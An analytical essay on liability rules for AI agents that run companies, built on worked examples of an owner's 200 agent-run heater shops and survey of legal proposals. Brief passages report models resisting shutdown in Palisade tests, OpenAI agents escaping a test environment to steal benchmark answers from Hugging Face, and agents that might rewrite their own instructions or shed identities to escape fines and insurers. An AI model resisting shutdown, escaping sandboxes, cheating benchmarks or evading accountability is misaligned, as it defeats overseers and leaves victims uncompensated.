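The argument gives agents with different goals a good reason to avoid sharing a company, but it gives agents with the same goals no reason to share one. Daniel's 200 copies all want to make money for him, so they resemble the twins who are happy if either succeeds. If each copy has its own company, a judgment that empties one leaves the other 199 operating. Pearson similarly objects that an agent could work through many companies, so a penalty on one would have only a fraction of the intended effect. An agent could also leak its key, and then a signature would no longer identify anyone in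 particular.

Arbel and colleagues reply that each new A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Carlton's taxi fleet is a closer comparison, since a single accident could cost far more than one of his companies held. An extra company would also have to cost nearly $90,000 a year to deter Daniel from dividing his shops. If he skips the checks, the shops have four fires in an average year. One A-corp holding all the shops and their $20 million would lose about $18 million a year on average, while the same shops divided among 200 companies would lose $400,000 in total.

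Competition could also favour careless companies. A careful shop spends $40,000 a year on checks and expects to lose another $1,000 to fires, while a careless shop expects to lose $2,000. About 82% of careless shops would go ten years without a fire, and they could charge less than the careful ones the whole time. Companies that waste their own resources tend to run out of money, but this happens much less to companies that harm strangers and pay little for it.

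Arbel and colleagues cite tests by the research group Palisade that give some evidence on whether AI systems treat their copies as interchangeable. Palisade told models that they were running on the only copy and would never run again, and models that already resisted being shut down resisted more. This could mean that a model resists losing one copy less strongly if others survive, which would make closing a single company a weak threat. But the wording also drew attention to the shutdown, and that alone might explain the result.

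Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners of A-corps, partly to persuade people to use A-corps. They add that if a human had no practical way to prevent the harm, making the human pay deters nothing. This argument leaves out Shavell's second result. Even if no check could prevent a fire, Daniel still decides how many shops to run, and he would close the least profitable ones if he had to pay for their fires. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

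The case of the twins suggests a simpler change. If copies with the same owner and goals should count as one agent, their companies should be liable for each other's debts.

### A human supervisor and a register of agents

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against any legal personhood for AI, so they would start with the human. They want someone with real control over every company, and they propose a national register of agents. Markovic compares its IDs to licence plates, each tying an agent to a human supervisor. Hoel and Aguirre would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. They suggest that new anti-money-laundering standards could deny banking to companies with no accountable human.

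With such a register, the fire victims could find Daniel in minutes. How much they could collect would depend on what "responsible" means. If he has to pay the company's debts himself, the proposal amounts to full liability, but if he only has to answer questions and obey court orders, the victims still get $100,000. Supervision is also hard to define for a fleet. In an eight-hour day Daniel could give each shop less than two and a half minutes, so a court would have to decide whether that counted as real control. If supervisors have to pay, some owners will hire nominees with no money.

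*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more detailed register, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would tie each registered AI system to at least one identified person or company. A machine-readable legal document would state what the system was allowed to do, and software would check its actions against the document while it ran. The paper counts anything an agent creates that is itself an agent, even a copy, as an agent under its definition. Elena's heating sub-agent would therefore need its own recorded authority, and the bookseller could have shown whose sub-agent it was.

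Recorded authority would be less useful for preventing the flood or the fires, because Elena's sub-agent had permission to control the heating and Daniel's agents have permission to buy heaters. A rule saying "buy only certified heaters" would let through a heater with a forged certificate. The register would also miss agents that nobody entered in it, and the same paper says most organisations already have AI agents in use that they never approved, often without the directors' knowledge.

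*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a voluntary register of agents, with three levels meant to encourage registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds legal protections to attract owners, and full registration requires a surety bond and an agreed way to settle disputes. Werbach expects the records to help insurers set prices, which would give owners another reason to register.

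The middle level is the weak point. Werbach proposes limited liability as an incentive, but if standard registration provides it, Daniel is protected without posting a bond. Arbel and colleagues also doubt that a voluntary register would be enough. Agents can lie about their credentials, a money launderer prefers a partner nobody can identify, and an honest business may not check because checking takes time and loses sales.

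### Making the person who profits pay

The agent's act also has to count as somebody's wrong, since software cannot commit one. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) illustrates the problem with the death of Wanda Holbrook. In 2015, a robot at a car parts plant entered an area where it should not have been and killed her. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to find an earlier careless act that led to her death.

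Diamantis would avoid this problem by treating an algorithm's conduct as the conduct of the corporation behind it. Company law already treats employees' conduct this way because a corporation controls what they do and benefits from it, and Diamantis argues that the same is true of a corporation's algorithms. He rejects making the algorithms themselves legal persons, partly because they can't be jailed and have no money to pay.

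For the heater shop, this would remove the argument over whether a program can be careless. But the corporation that runs the agent still has only $100,000. The rule would reach Daniel only if courts also asked who controlled and benefited from the companies. He can rewrite every agent's instructions and he takes the profits, so he would probably meet both tests. Parent would be a harder case, because Orphan, Inc. kept its own money and Parent did not know it existed. Owners could also try to separate control from benefit by having one company give the instructions and another receive the income. A court could respond by holding both companies liable.

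Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes that each AI system run an operating company with a fixed purpose. A holding company under human control would own the operating companies and bear ultimate liability. Brensing says a pilot using limited companies in the EU is in development. He compares the plan with a proposal by Okuno and Okuno, in which one LLC manages the AI model and each use of the model has a legally separate pool of assets.

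How much a holding company helps victims depends on what it owns. If Daniel moves his whole $50 million into it, victims can collect in full. If it owns only the shares in the 200 shops, ultimate liability adds nothing beyond the shops' own $20 million. The design by Okuno and Okuno would limit the damage from one bad use of a model. That would protect the owner's other businesses but leave victims with the same problem as the victims of a divided taxi fleet.

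### Agents with no owner to find

All these proposals need an identifiable principal, like Daniel. Pearson considers agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person or institution, perhaps because the creator has died or released the agent on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and stole the answers to a benchmark from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face would have known whom to sue. If an untraceable agent did the same, only the agent's own money would be available to pay damages.

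Pearson therefore explores whether such an agent should have to hold capital or insurance before operating. Companies that sell computing power could demand proof of registration, and a business that dealt with an unregistered agent could become liable for its actions. Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, compares an unregistered agent to a ship with no nationality, which the authorities may presume to be unlawful.

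Pearson acknowledges that this is circular, because an agent without a backer must already be able to do business outside the system to earn the capital it needs to register. Pearson still expects most agents to join, because unregistered wealth is hard to spend on property or enforceable contracts. Insurance has a similar weakness, because an agent that causes an accident could abandon its legal identity and apply again under a new one, hiding its record from the insurer. Pearson expects registration mainly to catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

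Fines might not work on the others at all, because an agent could rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer influenced it. However, an agent that gave up its money to escape fines would have trouble paying for computing power.

### One fire under five rules

Suppose now that Daniel is easy to find, courts hold the shops strictly liable, and one shop's heaters cause the $8 million fire. The table compares five rules, assuming that insurance premiums equal expected claims and that the insurer can see whether Daniel pays for checks.

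| Rule | Victims collect | Checks save Daniel, per shop each year | Does he pay for them? | A shop is worth running if it earns more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies with $100,000 each | $100,000 | $1,000 | No | $2,000 |
| At least $1 million of capital in each | $1 million | $10,000 | No | $20,000 |
| $2 million of insurance for each, priced by risk | $2.1 million | $21,000 | No | $42,000 |
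| All 200 companies liable together | $8 million | $80,000 | Yes | $120,000 |
| Daniel liable for everything | $8 million | $80,000 | Yes | $120,000 |

A careful shop costs $120,000 a year in checks and expected fire damage, so the last column shows how much each of the first three rules encourages Daniel to run shops that do more harm than good.

The capital rule may also reduce the number of shops, which the table doesn't show. Daniel can afford $1 million each for only 50 shops. Unless investors provide the other $150 million, he has to close three-quarters of his shops, and the average number of fires falls from four a year to one. The remaining 50 will be run as carelessly as before. He will keep the most profitable shops, which may not be the safest.

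Insurance fails here only because the limit is too low. The premium is $40,000 without checks and $20,000 with them. An insurer could insist on checks, but Daniel would then pay $60,000 for the premium and the checks together, and a rival insurer could win his business by charging $40,000 without requiring checks. With $3.9 million of cover plus the company's own $100,000, the checks would save just enough to cover their cost.

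Pooling the companies looks as good as full liability when there is one fire, but the $20 million pool covers only two and a half fires, and Daniel pays nothing for damage beyond that. If the pool has to last a year, checks on all the shops would cost $8 million and reduce his expected losses by about $5 million, from $18 million to $13 million, so he would skip them. With his whole $50 million at risk, the checks would save him about $15 million, and he would pay for them.

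Full liability works for Daniel because he is rich. If someone worth $300,000 ran the same shops, the checks would save them at most $3,000 per shop. For that principal, full liability is hardly better than leaving the companies separate, and only insurance or outside capital would put enough money at stake.

### When all 200 copies make the same mistake

The calculations so far treat the shops as independent, but copies of one agent are likely to share its weaknesses. Suppose a supplier's forged safety certificate that fools one copy fools them all. Each year there is then a 2% chance that all 200 shops sell the faulty heaters and cause $1.6 billion of damage. Checks at every shop still cost $8 million and cut the chance to 1%. They would prevent $16 million of expected harm, but Daniel would gain from them only if he had at least $800 million at stake.

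| Rule | Money for victims | Share of the damage | Checks save, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies with $100,000 each | $20 million | 1.25% | $200,000 |
| At least $1 million of capital in each | $200 million | 12.5% | $2 million |
| $2 million of insurance for each | $420 million | 26% | $4.2 million |
| All 200 companies liable together | $20 million | 1.25% | $200,000 |
| Daniel liable for everything | $50 million | 3% | $500,000 |

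No rule makes the checks worth their cost, but the rules now rank differently by how much they compensate victims. Full liability compensated the victims of one fire completely, but it relies on Daniel's fortune, which stays the same however many shops he opens. Capital and insurance requirements grow with the number of shops, so they now provide more compensation than full liability. The capital figure assumes that Daniel found outside investors. If he funded only 50 shops, they would cause $400 million of damage and hold $50 million, so victims would still recover an eighth of their losses.

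The insurance figure is optimistic too. An insurer collecting $40,000 a year from each of the 200 shops takes in $8 million a year. If one bad batch of heaters affected every shop, it would have to pay out fifty years of premiums at once. Raising the cover to $4 million per shop would make the checks worthwhile in theory, but the insurer would then need $800 million available for such a batch.

Precautions that protect every copy at once are more promising. One person could verify a new supplier's certificate before any of the 200 agents ordered from it. If this cost $100,000 a year and cut the risk by the same one percentage point, it would pay for itself even under the weakest rule, where it would save Daniel $200,000. He would still have far too little incentive to take more expensive precautions. That reduction is worth $16 million a year to society, but Daniel would spend at most $500,000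 on it even if he were fully liable.

The developer of the model is better able than Daniel to fix a fault that many customers share. Hoel and Aguirre propose making developers of opaque agents bear more of the damage, which would give some of them a reason to fix such faults. A large developer has much more money than Daniel, but the possible damage also grows with each customer.

Pausing the other copies when one fails could also help. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* distinguishes permanently deleting an AI system from suspending it with its model and state saved. The paper is about AI systems that might one day have rights, but suspension is also an easy remedy for a fleet. If the first fire happened after ten shops had sold the heaters, an immediate pause could limit the damage to about $80 million. It would not help if all 200 shops had already delivered them.

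### What stricter rules could cost

Full liability can discourage useful work, because Daniel would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a careful shop earns him $100,000 a year and saves its customers $60,000 through lower prices. The shop is worth $160,000 to society and costs $120,000, but Daniel would close it. He might also close profitable shops for fear of losing everything he owns. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the related argument that strict liability would impede the use of agents if principals had no practical way to manage the risk, including by insuring it. That is a better reason to develop the insurance market alongside the liability rule than to leave the loss with people whose homes burned down.

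A strict rule also gives Daniel a reason to leave. Full liability costs him $118,000 more per shop than separate shells do, or $23.6 million a year for the fleet. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warned of this kind of flight when they defended Delaware's plan. Pearson compares the danger to an 80% capital requirement for banks, which would drive much of their lending to less regulated firms.

A rule is easiest to escape when it depends on where a company registers. Daniel's customers will not move to the Marshall Islands with him, and he still needs computing power and a way to receive payments. Arbel and colleagues would therefore enforce registration where agents buy computing power or enter the American market, much as ports enforce insurance requirements for tankers. A legislature could also make Daniel liable for using the agents instead of for owning the companies, because the law of the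 place where a company is formed usually determines its owners' liability. Hoel and Aguirre say they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies formed elsewhere.

Making the principal the only defendant is risky. If Daniel died, hid or lost his fortune, and the law had abolished the shops' companies, the fire victims might have nobody to sue. ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, has published a proposal that would keep a defendant available without giving AI much legal power. Under this proposal, the law might let entities that run almost entirely by themselves be sued and buy insurance, but give them no other legal rights.

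The shop's company can also remain liable alongside its owner. If Daniel disappeared with the rest of his money, full liability would get the victims only the $100,000 still in the company. If the law had also required $2 million of insurance and let victims sue the insurer directly, they could collect $2.1 million without finding him.
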